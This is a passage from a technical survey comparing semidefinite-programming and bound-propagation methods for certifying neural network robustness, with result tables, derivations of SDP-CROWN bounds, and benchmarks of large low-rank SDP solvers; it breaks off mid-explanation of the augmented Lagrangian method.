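*Beta-CROWN* introduced a branch-and-bound verifier, β-CROWN, that soon outperformed SDP-FO. On seven of the SDP-FO networks, it was about a thousand times faster and had higher verified accuracy on average. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduced BICCOS, a method that adds linear constraints the verifier infers during the search. The next table lists these results beside the older ones. The attack upper bounds differ slightly between the papers, so only figures from the same paper are strictly comparable.

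| Network | SDP-FO (attack bound) | β-CROWN | BICCOS | Attack bound for the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A, digits, 0.3 | 43.4% (80.0%) | 71.0% | 75.5% | 76.5% |
| CNN-A, photos | 39.6% (53.8%) | 45.5% | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A, photos, stronger training attacks | 40.0% (49.4%) | 46.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CNN-B, photos | 32.8% (64.0%) | 47.5% | 54.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B, photos, stronger training attacks | 46.0% (62.0%) | 56.0% | 62.0% | 63.5% |

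BICCOS took 2 to 18 seconds per image. On four of the five networks it came within 1.5 points of the attack bound, so the attack bound there is close to the true robust accuracy. Most of what SDP-FO missed on these networks was provable. On CNN-B with ordinary adversarial training, about 20 of the 31 points that SDP-FO missed were provable.

A weak relaxation that a graphics processor can solve thousands of times thus did better than a strong one that takes hours to solve once. BICCOS still had its largest gap, 10.5 points, on CNN-B, so the larger network was harder for both approaches.

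### Balls and boxes

The factorized verifier of Chiu and Zhang solves the SDP relaxation with much less computation on small networks. They ran every method on three digit-classifying networks from Salman and colleagues, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, using an Apple M1 laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The table below gives the number of images out of 1,000 that each method certified for the adversarially trained network, and the average time per image. The version of the factorized verifier shown includes activation ranges from the best LP. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2021 and 2022 verification competitions, had a time limit of 300 seconds.

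| Allowed change | Attack bound | Factorized SDP | α,β-CROWN | Best LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance 1.0 | 774 | 762 (47 s) | 672 (24 s) | 209 (8 s) |
| Euclidean distance 1.3 | 614 | 569 (38 s) | 399 (94 s) | 25 (10 s) |
| Euclidean distance 1.5 | 471 | 411 (56 s) | 248 (138 s) | 11 (11 s) |
| 0.10 per pixel | 831 | 791 (87 s) | 791 (2 s) | 314 (16 s) |
| 0.13 per pixel | 731 | 632 (102 s) | 673 (11 s) | 46 (17 s) |
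| 0.15 per pixel | 626 | 484 (127 s) | 535 (22 s) | 11 (15 s) |

The best-known result is in the top row, where the factorized verifier left only 12 images undecided. This result depends on the shape of the input set. The factorized verifier beats α,β-CROWN by a wide margin when the set is a ball, but on boxes α,β-CROWN matches or beats it and runs several times faster. This is probably because bound propagation encloses a ball in a box, which loosens its bounds.

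On the other two classifiers, the factorized verifier kept a small lead even for boxes. On the one trained to do well on an LP bound, it certified 855 images at 0.10 per pixel, compared with 818 for α,β-CROWN. The reported average times were 125 seconds and 0.2 seconds, respectively. But α,β-CROWN failed on at least 37 provably robust images, and spending its full 300 seconds on each would alone have added 11 seconds to its average over 1,000 images. Either the average leaves out unsolved images or the tool stopped early. The laptop may also have held α,β-CROWN back, because bound propagation gains most from a powerful graphics processor.

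Chiu and colleagues, including both developers of the factorized verifier, later used that verifier as a baseline for a method that puts semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation instead of solving the whole SDP.

### Deeper networks

The SDP relaxation loosens with depth, so two hidden layers are a mild test. Chiu and Zhang also trained digit classifiers with four, six and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons and compared the average bounds over 90 image–label pairs. Without activation ranges, the factorized verifier became loose at six layers, and at nine it was looser than the best LP. With ranges from that LP, its bounds were much tighter than the LP's at every depth. They do not report how many images were certified for these networks, so it is unclear how many proofs the tighter bounds would have yielded.

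Lan and colleagues do give such counts, for a method that adds branch and bound to the layer-by-layer SDP of Batten and colleagues. Branch and bound usually splits on whether a ReLU is on or off, but they base their splits on the fact that the SDP relaxation lets the matrix entry for a square exceed the square of the value, as happens with x₂ in the running example.

For each neuron, the product condition is a quadratic expression in the neuron's inputs and its output. Lan and colleagues prove that the matrix of this expression has at most one negative eigenvalue. If the relaxation had no excess along the corresponding eigenvectors, it would be exact. Let t be the combination of inputs and output that one of these eigenvectors defines, let s be the relaxation's value for t², and suppose that t lies between l and u. The method adds the constraint

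s ≤ (l + u)t − lu,

which is the chord of the parabola t² between l and u. The excess s − t² can then be at most (u − l)²/4, so halving the interval cuts the largest possible excess to a quarter. The algorithm repeatedly picks the t whose excess contributes most, splits its interval at the midpoint and solves one SDP for each half. With enough splits, the bound converges to the true margin.

The results below are percentages of 100 images. MOSEK solved the SDPs on a 32-core processor with 256 gigabytes of memory, and β-CROWN also used a graphics processor. The pixel change was 0.1 for the first three networks, 0.026 for the next two, 0.015 for the network with 200 neurons per layer, and 2/255 for the photo classifier.

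| Hidden layers | Attack bound | Full-matrix SDP | SDP split by layer | With branch and bound | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, 100 and 50 neurons | 94 | 82 | 91 | 92 (2,161 s) | 88 (8 s) |
| 500 neurons, trained on an LP bound | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 (284 s) | 80 (0.1 s) |
| 500 neurons, trained on an SDP bound | 84 | 80 | 84 | 84 (6,800 s) | 76 (65 s) |
| Five of 100 | 91 | 52 | 75 | 80 (1,379 s) | 78 (238 s) |
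| Eight of 100 | 86 | 22 | 35 | 47 (625 s) | 69 (461 s) |
| Five of 200 | 96 | 76 | 92 | 93 (3,875 s) | 84 (190 s) |
| Two of 20, photos | 20 | 16 | 17 | 18 (5,315 s) | 17 (0.3 s) |

On networks with up to five hidden layers, the SDP with branch and bound matched or beat β-CROWN in accuracy but was much slower. With eight layers, its gap to the attack bound rose from 11 points to 39, and β-CROWN certified 22 more images out of 100. The two networks have the same width and pixel change, so they differ mainly in depth. The effect of width is harder to judge from the table because the wider network was tested with a smaller pixel change.

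Branching itself contributed little. Branching and the extra constraints introduced with it together added 12 points on the eight-layer network and 5 or fewer elsewhere. The average time rose by less than half in every case. Since each split requires solving two more SDPs, most images cannot have had many splits. β-CROWN can make far more splits because each of its bounds takes so little computation.

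### One SDP for all labels

In July 2026, Boyer and colleagues tested their SDP, which covers all wrong labels in a single problem. They removed always-on neurons and added many constraints formed by multiplying valid inequalities. They ran MOSEK on a 64-core processor with 264 gigabytes of memory.

The digit classifiers had to be retrained but have the same shapes as those in earlier SDP papers. On the nine-layer network with 200 neurons per layer, the new combined method certified 71 of 100 images in an average of 5,054 seconds each, while the older split version certified 56 in 906 seconds each. On the network with 100 neurons per layer, the combined method certified only 25 of 96 images in 5,896 seconds each, while the split version certified 41 in 559 seconds each. A test on ten images with this smaller network suggests that pruning caused the weaker result, because it reduced the number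 of certified images more for the combined method than for the older ones.

In return, pruning cut the running time of the combined method by more than 60% when always-on neurons outnumbered undecided ones by at least 1.5 to 1. Combining the labels kept the time per image roughly constant as the number of classes rose from 5 to 67 on a mixture of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing, while solving a separate SDP for each label took increasingly long.

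The largest test used CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes, and the method certified 121 of 139 images under easy conditions. The network classified only those 139 of 1,000 images correctly, and the allowed pixel change was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Boyer and colleagues give no attack upper bound for any of their networks, so it is unknown how many of the other 18 images were robust.

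### Exact answers on random networks

The doubly non-negative relaxation gives the tightest bounds of any SDP in these experiments, but it was tested on the smallest networks. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested their factorized version on networks with random weights between −1 and 1. The basic test network has two inputs, one hidden layer of ten neurons and one output. Over 100 such networks, the rank-2 solver matched the exact answer in 95% of queries, while the standard SDP relaxation left significant gaps.

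They then varied the width of the hidden layer and, separately, the number of hidden layers, with four neurons in each. The standard SDP bound loosened, but the doubly non-negative bound stayed within 0.0001 of the exact answer in most instances. The relaxation itself was nearly always exact, so the remaining errors came mainly from the local solver stopping at the wrong point.

An exact method can easily handle networks this small. Ten ReLUs have at most 1,024 on–off patterns, and Zhang and colleagues computed the exact answers with a standard mixed-integer solver. The tests therefore measure only the quality of the relaxation.

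The evidence on speed is weaker. Zhang and colleagues timed the factorized method against a direct interior-point solve on toy networks with k hidden layers of k neurons. The direct solve was faster for small k, but it slowed sharply as k grew and ran out of memory at k = 11. The factorized method's time grew roughly linearly over the same range.

This comparison favors the factorized method in two ways. The toy networks have all weights equal to 1, all biases equal to 0, and a single point as the input set, so each network has only one possible output and there is nothing to search for. In the paper's experiments, the solver starts from the network's activations at the midpoint of the input set. If the timing test also used this starting point, the solver began at the solution.

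The timing also leaves out half the task, the search for a certificate. Zhang and colleagues solve that full-size SDP with an interior-point method, which would probably hit the same memory limit at k = 11 as the direct solve.

### Size against gap

The next table lists the main results on trained networks, ordered by n, the number of inputs plus activations. The last column gives the accuracy gap in percentage points.

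| Network | n | Method | Allowed change | Verified | Attack bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100, digits | 984 | Factorized SDP | Distance 1.0 | 76.2% | 77.4% | 1.2 |
| The same network | 984 | Factorized SDP | 0.10 per pixel | 79.1% | 83.1% | 4.0 |
| Layers of 200, 100 and 50, digits | 1,134 | SDP-FO | 0.1 per pixel | 91.0% | 93.4% | 2.4 |
| Five hidden layers of 100, digits | 1,284 | SDP branch and bound | 0.026 per pixel | 80% | 91% | 11 |
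| Eight hidden layers of 100, digits | 1,584 | SDP branch and bound | 0.026 per pixel | 47% | 86% | 39 |
| Five hidden layers of 200, digits | 1,784 | SDP branch and bound | 0.015 per pixel | 93% | 96% | 3 |
| CNN-A, digits | about 10,000 | SDP-FO | 0.1 per pixel | 87.8% | 95.2% | 7.4 |
| CNN-A, photos | about 10,000 | SDP-FO | 2/255 per pixel | 39.6% | 53.8% | 14.2 |
| CNN-B, photos | about 20,000 | SDP-FO | 2/255 per pixel | 32.8% | 64.0% | 31.2 |

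Size alone does not predict the gap. The widest gap is for a network with n below 2,000 but eight hidden layers, and CNN-A's gap is twice as wide on photos as on digits. Only two comparisons keep the data, the allowed change and the method fixed: five versus eight hidden layers, and CNN-A versus CNN-B. In both, the larger network's gap is more than twice as wide.

Small classifiers are useful here because other methods can come close to the exact answer on them, which shows what an SDP verifier missed. The verifier's failures on these classifiers are more informative about large networks than its successes, because Zhang's analysis gives a reason to expect the looseness at eight layers to continue at greater depth, but no theorem extends the tightness at two layers to networks with dozens. The experiments also cover only ReLU networks with at most about 2 million parameters, so they cannot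 show whether a solver would finish, or find useful multipliers, at a hundred thousand times that size.

Most of the networks in the table also had adversarial training, which makes them easier to verify. The gap was wider for a normally trained digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Dathathri and colleagues verified 28.0% of images against an attack bound of 46.6%, even though they halved the allowed pixel change to 0.05. They point out that production-scale training pipelines are often hard to modify, so a verifier for large models would probably have to work on networks that were not trained to be easy to verify.

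## Experiments that put semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation

Chiu and colleagues designed SDP-CROWN to combine the tightness of an SDP with the speed of bound propagation. It replaces the single large SDP with a small one for each layer, solves each small SDP with a formula, and passes the result backwards as an ordinary linear bound.

### One ReLU layer over a ball

Suppose the inputs z to a layer of ReLUs lie in a ball with center ẑ and radius r. The backward pass reaches this layer with a weighted sum c·ReLU(z) and needs a linear lower bound g·z + h that holds on the whole ball. For a given slope g, the task is to find a large constant h that keeps the bound valid.

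Inside the ball, ‖z − ẑ‖² − r² is never positive. Adding a positive multiple of it therefore never raises the value, so for any λ > 0,

c·ReLU(z) − g·z ≥ c·ReLU(z) − g·z + (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − r²).

The right-hand side is a sum of terms that each involve one neuron, so we can minimize over each neuron separately. For positive zᵢ, the terms that contain it are (cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ)zᵢ + λzᵢ²/2. For negative zᵢ, they are (gᵢ + λẑᵢ)|zᵢ| + λzᵢ²/2. The smaller of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ), where

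φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

Adding up the neurons and the remaining constants gives

h = −½[λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ].

Chiu and colleagues reach the same formula by taking an SDP relaxation with a 3 × 3 matrix for each neuron and solving its dual by hand.

The running example shows the gain when its input set is the unit ball, x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, instead of the box. The true maximum of x₃ + x₄ is still 2, at the input (1, 0). Bounding the two ReLU arguments separately puts each in [−√2, √2], and the chords then give x₃ + x₄ ≤ x₁ + √2, which can reach 2.414. Together, the arguments fill a ball with center 0 and radius √2. An upper bound on x₃ + x₄ follows from a lower bound on −x₃ − x₄, for which c = (−1, −1). Keeping the slope of the chords gives g = (−½, −½). Both φᵢ then equal −½, so h = −½(2λ + 1/(2λ)). The best choice, λ = ½, gives h = −1. Hence x₃ + x₄ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, which matches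 the true maximum.

In a deeper network, the verifier runs the usual backward pass and changes only the constants. For each layer, it needs a ball that contains all the layer's possible arguments. It can center the ball on the layer's arguments for the original image and set the radius to ρ times the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Each layer adds one parameter, λ, which the verifier tunes together with α-CROWN's slopes in 300 gradient steps. Every positive λ gives a valid bound, so the method avoids SDP-FO's final eigenvalue calculation. It needs only the spectral norms, which are the same for every image.

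### Results with up to 65,000 neurons

Chiu and colleagues tested SDP-CROWN on 200 images per network with one V100 GPU. The next table shows most of their results. Neuron counts include inputs and outputs, and the baseline in the last column uses only the network's Lipschitz constant.

| Network | Neurons | Distance allowed | Attack bound | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN | BICCOS | Lipschitz baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
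| Two layers of 100, digits | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 1.5% | 38% | 29% |
| ConvSmall, digits | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 0% | 17% | 77.5% |
| ConvLarge, digits | 48,858 | 0.3 | 84% | 79.5% (88 s) | 0% | 0% | 77% |
| CNN-A, photos | 9,326 | 24/255 | 55.5% | 49% (12 s) | 7.5% | 20% | 39% |
| CNN-B, photos | 15,876 | 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% (16 s) | 0% | 3% | 33% |
| ConvLarge, photos | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 2.5% | 6% | 47.5% |

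On the last network, which has 2.47 million parameters, SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image and α-CROWN took 47, so the tighter constants added little computation. BICCOS, which comes close to exact answers on boxes, proved almost nothing on the larger networks even with 300 seconds per image.

A comparison with a full SDP is possible only on the smallest network. There the factorized verifier of Chiu and Zhang reached 53% in 0.3 hours per image, about 400 times as long as SDP-CROWN took to reach 32.5%. This comparison does not support the SDP-CROWN paper's claim that its bounds approach the tightness of SDP methods. SDP-CROWN also did worse than BICCOS on this network. It came much closer to the attack bound on the convolutional networks, where the allowed distances were less than a third as large.

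The 53% figure is doubtful. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, and their attack found counterexamples for all but 50.5% of the images. SDP-CROWN, α-CROWN and the Lipschitz baseline scored exactly as before, which suggests that the network and images were the same. If so, the factorized verifier wrongly counted at least five of its 106 images as robust, perhaps because of numerical errors. The full SDP was still far ahead of the 2025 version of SDP-CROWN.

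### What the Lipschitz constant proves by itself

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the distance between two inputs. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K and equals m at a given picture, no change to the picture smaller than m/K can alter the label. The baseline in the table estimates K by multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers, which takes about a second or less per network.

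This simple baseline beat every version of bound propagation without semidefinite bounds on all but the smallest network. On the largest network, it proved 47.5% of images robust and SDP-CROWN proved 63.5%, so the network's small Lipschitz constant accounts for much of SDP-CROWN's result. SDP-CROWN's results were between 2.5 and 16.5 percentage points higher than the baseline's.

An SDP can also tighten the Lipschitz constant itself. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced LipSDP, which does this by comparing two runs of the network. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so if its inputs in the two runs differ by Δz and its outputs by Δx, then Δx(Δz − Δx) ≥ 0. LipSDP adds these inequalities with multipliers and searches for the smallest constant that follows from them. In the tests by Chiu and colleagues, it raised verified accuracy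 by at most 2 points over multiplying the norms. On one digit network, it took 0.9 hours to raise verified accuracy from 77.5% to 78.5%, and it was too slow to run on the largest networks.

Researchers have since split LipSDP by layer, much as SDP-CROWN splits the verification SDP. *ECLipsE* (2024) solves one small SDP per layer, and its faster version uses a formula for each layer instead but gives a looser bound. Another variant, EP-LipSDP, turns the whole problem into an eigenvalue optimization without loosening the optimal bound, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026). But *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) concluded that LipSDP-based methods generally still scaled much worse than multiplying norms.

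### Why the 2025 method needs small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues retrained every network in the table to have a small Lipschitz constant, because SDP-CROWN depends on the balls it propagates. A weight matrix usually turns a ball into a tilted, stretched ellipsoid, and enclosing this ellipsoid in a new ball adds points that no input can produce.

One of their examples is a layer with arguments 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. It maps the unit disc to an ellipse with half-axes of about 1.62 and 0.62. The enclosing ball has radius 1.62, so it is 2.6 times too wide in the ellipse's narrow direction. An extension of SDP-CROWN uses ellipsoids instead of balls, but their axes must line up with the individual neurons, so they still fit a tilted ellipsoid badly. In general, the excess width grows with the ratio of the largest to the smallest stretch of the suitably rescaled weight matrix.

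The excess also compounds over layers. After Lipschitz training, the products of spectral norms range from 0.79 to 5.13. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues found products between 325 and 1,132 for five networks without this training. One of them, an adversarially trained photo classifier called CNN-A-Adv, has a product of 632. The norms therefore guarantee only that moving its input a distance of 32/255 changes its scores by at most 79, which is too loose a bound to be useful. Accordingly, the Lipschitz baseline proved no images robust for any of the five networks. SDP-CROWN proved 9% of images robust on CNN-A-Adv, fewer than BICCOS did.

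A second loss comes from the slopes. SDP-CROWN improves only the constant and takes the slopes from α-CROWN, which chooses them for a box. This loses nothing for a ball centered at zero, but for other centers, a different slope can give a better bound than any choice of λ can achieve with the α-CROWN slopes.

### Keeping the affine image

The 2026 version, affine-image SDP-CROWN, optimizes the slopes freely and describes a layer's arguments as z = Wx + b, where x ranges over an ellipsoid that encloses the previous layer's outputs. This affine image of the ellipsoid keeps the tilt that the enclosing ball loses. If the specification is a ball, the affine image is exact for the first layer. Errors from the earlier ellipsoids carry over to later layers.

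The earlier derivation carries over with a separate multiplier λⱼ for each neuron. Write x = x̂ + Du, where D is the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-axes and u has length at most 1. The expression to bound is now Σλⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)², which equals uᵀMu with

M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D.

If σ is at least the largest eigenvalue of M, then uᵀMu is at most σ, and a valid constant is

h = −½[σ + Σ(φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²)].

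This omits two other sets of multipliers, one for the intervals and one for the axis-aligned ellipsoids that the method also keeps. Setting all λⱼ equal and bounding the eigenvalue by the squared spectral norm of WD recovers the 2025 formula.

The difficulty is that λ changes at every optimization step, and enforcing the eigenvalue condition exactly would mean solving a dense SDP each time. Affine-image SDP-CROWN uses scaled diagonal dominance instead. For any positive numbers lᵢ, the largest eigenvalue of M is at most the largest of the row sums

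Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|.

This is Gershgorin's circle theorem applied to a rescaled matrix with the same eigenvalues. In the two-neuron example above, with both λⱼ equal to 1, M has diagonal entries 2.5 and 0.5, off-diagonal entries −0.5, and a largest eigenvalue of 2.618. Without scaling, the absolute row sums are 3 and 1, so σ = 3. With l₂/l₁ = 0.236, both sums equal 2.618 and the bound is exact. The verifier tunes the scaling along with its other parameters, and any positive scaling gives a valid bound.

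For larger matrices, even the best scaling usually leaves a gap between the row-sum bound and the true eigenvalue, because the row sums ignore the signs of the off-diagonal entries. The gap is small when most of these entries are zero, as in a convolutional layer, where two inputs interact only if they appear in the same window. With 4 × 4 windows, each pixel interacts with at most a 7 × 7 patch around it. In a dense layer without this sparsity, with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 neurons and independent random weights, the bound is about 20 times the true eigenvalue, a factor that grows with the square root of the width. Forming M also takes on the order of n³ operations. Trained weights are not random, but the affine image would probably still help much less in wide dense layers.

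### Results without Lipschitz training

The five networks without Lipschitz training use two architectures. The two digit networks have the same layers as ConvSmall, with 5,598 neurons and 166,406 parameters each. The three photo networks have the same layers as CNN-A, with 9,326 neurons and 214,918 parameters each. CNN-A-Adv4 is a second adversarially trained version of CNN-A.

| Network and training | Distance allowed | Attack bound | BICCOS | SDP-CROWN (2025) | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | With branch and bound |
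|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.15 | 98% | 30.5% | 42% | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.25 | 98.5% | 3.5% | 33% | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) |
| Photos, ordinary | 8/255 | 75.5% | 25% | 34.5% | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) |
| Photos, CNN-A-Adv | 32/255 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 9% | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) |
| Photos, CNN-A-Adv4 | 32/255 | 53% | 13.5% | 14.5% | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) |

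On CNN-A-Adv, the new bounds raised verified accuracy from 9% to 39.5%, and branch and bound raised it to 49%, which is 14.5 points below the attack bound. The gap is 11 to 14 points on three of the other networks and only 2 points on the adversarially trained digit classifier. To save time in branch and bound, the verifier computes the affine-image term once, before any splitting, and reuses it in every case.

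The new method also closes most of the gap to the full SDP on the small digit network with two layers of 100 neurons. It proved 44% of images robust in 2.1 seconds each. With branch and bound, it proved 49.5% robust in 8.4 seconds each, close to the new attack bound of 50.5%. On the largest photo network, it proved 66.5% of images robust, or 70.5% with branch and bound, in under 15 seconds per image.

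Three features of the experiments limit what they imply about scale. All the networks with more than 10,000 neurons had Lipschitz training. On the five networks without it, the verifier used the affine image only for the first layer, which is a convolution. Every input set was a ball, although the theory also covers boxes. The method currently supports only ReLU networks.

### Training for verifiability

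Lipschitz training made verification easier but considerably reduced accuracy. After an ordinary training run, a new network is trained from scratch to imitate the first while keeping its spectral norms small. On unaltered digits, ConvSmall was 87.5% accurate after Lipschitz training, compared with 98.5% after ordinary training. On photos, CNN-A's accuracy was 62% instead of 80.5%.

A better verifier can make this sacrifice unnecessary. Affine-image SDP-CROWN with branch and bound proved the adversarially trained network robust to changes of up to 0.25 on 96.5% of digits. The Lipschitz-trained network cannot match that at any distance, because it misclassifies 12.5% of the unaltered digits. The comparison is less clear on photos, because the verifier proved 54% of images robust on the Lipschitz-trained network and 49% on CNN-A-Adv, but tested CNN-A-Adv at a larger distance.

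Other kinds of training for verifiability have a similar drawback. Certified training uses a verifier's bound as part of the training loss, and the leading methods use interval arithmetic, which gives the loosest bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the resulting networks generally perform far worse on unaltered data than conventional ones. They tuned each method across the whole trade-off between ordinary and verified accuracy, and found that many published results came from poorly tuned methods and that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested.

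*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on size. It trained image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, using operations that never increase distances, mainly orthogonal matrices, shifts of the image and absolute values. The proof for each image then requires little more than running the network and reading off the margin. Earlier designs, such as the AOL and SLL layers, limited the Lipschitz constant by rescaling the weights with row sums of |AᵀA|, where A is the weight matrix. This is the same kind of bound as scaled diagonal dominance, applied during training instead of verification.

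On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the 2-billion-parameter model classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly and was provably robust on 41.2% to changes within a distance of 36/255. A version trained for distances of up to 1 classified 41.0% correctly and was provably robust on 22.4% at that distance. The best ordinary classifiers reach about 90% on unaltered images. Doubling the model from 1 to 2 billion parameters added only 0.9 points of verified accuracy at the smaller distance and 1.3 at the larger. An earlier model with 86 million parameters reached 40.7% at the smaller distance, although it used extra generated training images.

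### Could a frontier model have Lipschitz training?

LipNeXt omits attention, the operation language models use to combine information from different tokens, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Attention multiplies functions of its inputs together, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs, and standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) lists the usual remedies, including replacing the attention formula, changing the normalization layers and giving less weight to each layer's contribution.

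Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested such changes on language models with 145 million parameters. They limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. The results for next-token prediction were:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | None | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| Tight limit on weights | 10 | 21.2% | 5.05 |
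| Looser limit | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| Loosest limit, four times the training text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 3.28 |

A loss of 3.28 corresponds to choosing among about 27 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 5.05 to choosing among about 156. So the model with a useful bound was a much worse language model, and the models with competitive accuracy had bounds too large to prove anything useful. The bounds may be very loose, since the largest activation observed in the last model was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Computing them more tightly could improve the trade-off. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a small transformer on Shakespeare's text with a bound below 2 and a lower loss than a published baseline, though they caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned.

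Existing language models are no easier to certify. *BlockCert* (2025) assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 because nobody can currently prove it for all the blocks of a real transformer. The paper certifies only local bounds, for selected sublayers of TinyLlama, a small open language model.

Applying the 2025 recipe to a frontier model would require a second full training run, and there is no evidence so far that the second model would keep the first one's abilities. The developer would also have to deploy the second model, because a proof about it does not apply to the first unless somebody bounds the difference between the two over the whole input set.

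## Benchmarks of low-rank solvers on other semidefinite programs

Verifiers that solve the full SDP relaxation have handled at most about 20,000 activations, but general-purpose solvers now handle SDPs whose matrices have millions of rows. *cuHALLaR* (Aguirre, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2025) solved an SDP with 8 million rows and 320 million constraints in 142 seconds on a single H200 graphics processor. Storing half of the matrix, which is enough because it is symmetric, would take 256 terabytes. The solver stored only a factor with three columns, which takes less than 200 megabytes. A verification SDP with as many rows could cover a network with 400 times as many activations as CNN-B, the larger of the two convolutional networks that SDP-FO verified.

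### Record sizes

Most of the test problems come from graph theory and signal recovery. Much of the convergence theory concerns the maximum-cut (Max-Cut) relaxation. Matrix completion fills in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix, and phase retrieval reconstructs a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements. The stable set relaxation bounds the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. Quadratic assignment matches one set of objects to another to minimize an objective that depends on pairs of matches.

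cuLoRADS was the first of these solvers to run on graphics processors. In *Accelerating Low-Rank Factorization-Based Semidefinite Programming Algorithms on GPU* (2024), it solved an SDP with 6,000 rows and 2.1 million constraints in 0.2 seconds, compared with 5,006 seconds for the commercial solver COPT. In *New Understandings and Computation on Augmented Lagrangian Methods for Low-Rank Semidefinite Programming*, Ding, Lu and Yang (2025) credit cuLoRADS with solving SDPs of more than a hundred million rows in minutes, and introduce their own solver, ALORA.

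In July 2026, Li and colleagues released CARDAL, which spreads the constraints, the columns of the factor or the blocks of the matrix over several processors. In November, *A Low-Rank Augmented Lagrangian Frank-Wolfe-Based Method for SDPs...* (Aguirre, Monteiro and Sujanani, 2026) presented HALLaR+, a successor to cuHALLaR. The table lists some of the largest published runs. The cuLoRADS row comes from the HALLaR+ paper, which ran both solvers on the same problem.

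| Solver | Problem | Rows | Constraints | Rank | Relative error | Processors | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cuLoRADS | Matrix completion | 2 million | 261 million | 30 | 10⁻⁵ | One H200 | 4,124 s |
| HALLaR+ | Matrix completion | 2 million | 261 million | 3 | 10⁻⁵ | One H200 | 31 s |
| cuHALLaR | Matrix completion | 8 million | 320 million | 3 | 10⁻⁵ | One H200 | 142 s |
| cuHALLaR | Phase retrieval | 3.2 million | 38 million | 14 | 10⁻⁵ | One H200 | 584 s |
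| ALORA | Max-Cut | 24 million | 24 million | Not given | 10⁻⁵ | One A100 | 308 s |
| HALLaR+ | Stable set | 8.4 million | 97 million | 2 | 10⁻⁵ | One H200 | 44 s |
| HALLaR+ | Quadratic assignment | 160,000 | 160,400 | 465 | 10⁻⁴ | One H200 | 4,096 s |
| CARDAL | Vehicle landing | 57,000 | 2.6 million | Not given | 10⁻⁴ | Four H100s | 686 s |
| CARDAL | Electronic structure | 11,704 | 33 million | Not given | 10⁻² | Four H100s | 78 s |

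Two solvers can report the same error but differ in accuracy because they scale the error differently. ALORA divides the total constraint violation by the Euclidean length of the vector of right-hand sides, while cuHALLaR divides it by the sum of their absolute values. On a Max-Cut problem with 24 million rows, this makes ALORA's test about 4,900 times stricter at the same tolerance.

### The augmented Lagrangian method

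All of these solvers build on the augmented Lagrangian method. Write the SDP as

minimize ⟨C, X⟩ subject to 𝒜(X) = b,

where X has no negative eigenvalues and 𝒜(X) lists the left-hand sides of the constraints. The augmented Lagrangian adds two terms to the objective:

L(X, p) = ⟨C, X⟩ + p·(b − 𝒜(X)) + (β/2)‖b − 𝒜(X)‖².

The first added term contains the multipliers p, as in an ordinary Lagrangian, and the second penalizes constraint violations. A penalty alone would need a very large β to enforce the constraints accurately, which would make the problem badly conditioned. Adjusting the multipliers lets β stay moderate.

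The smallest Max-Cut problem shows how this works. Two vertices joined by one edge have vectors v₁ and v₂, and the task is to minimize v₁·v₂ subject to |v₁|² = |v₂|² = 1. The answer is −1, which opposite vectors attain. With β = 2 and both multipliers at zero, the function to minimize is

v₁·v₂ + (1 − |v₁|²)² + (1 − |v₂|²)².

Its minimum is at opposite vectors with squared length 1.25, because lengthening the vectors slightly lowers the objective by more than it raises the penalty. Each constraint is off by −0.25, so each multiplier becomes 0 + 2 × (−0.25) = −0.5. The function then equals ½|v₁ + v₂|² − 1 plus the penalty, and its minimum is −1, at opposite vectors of length one.

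For a large SDP, the solver replaces X with UUᵀ, where U is thin, and repeats these steps:

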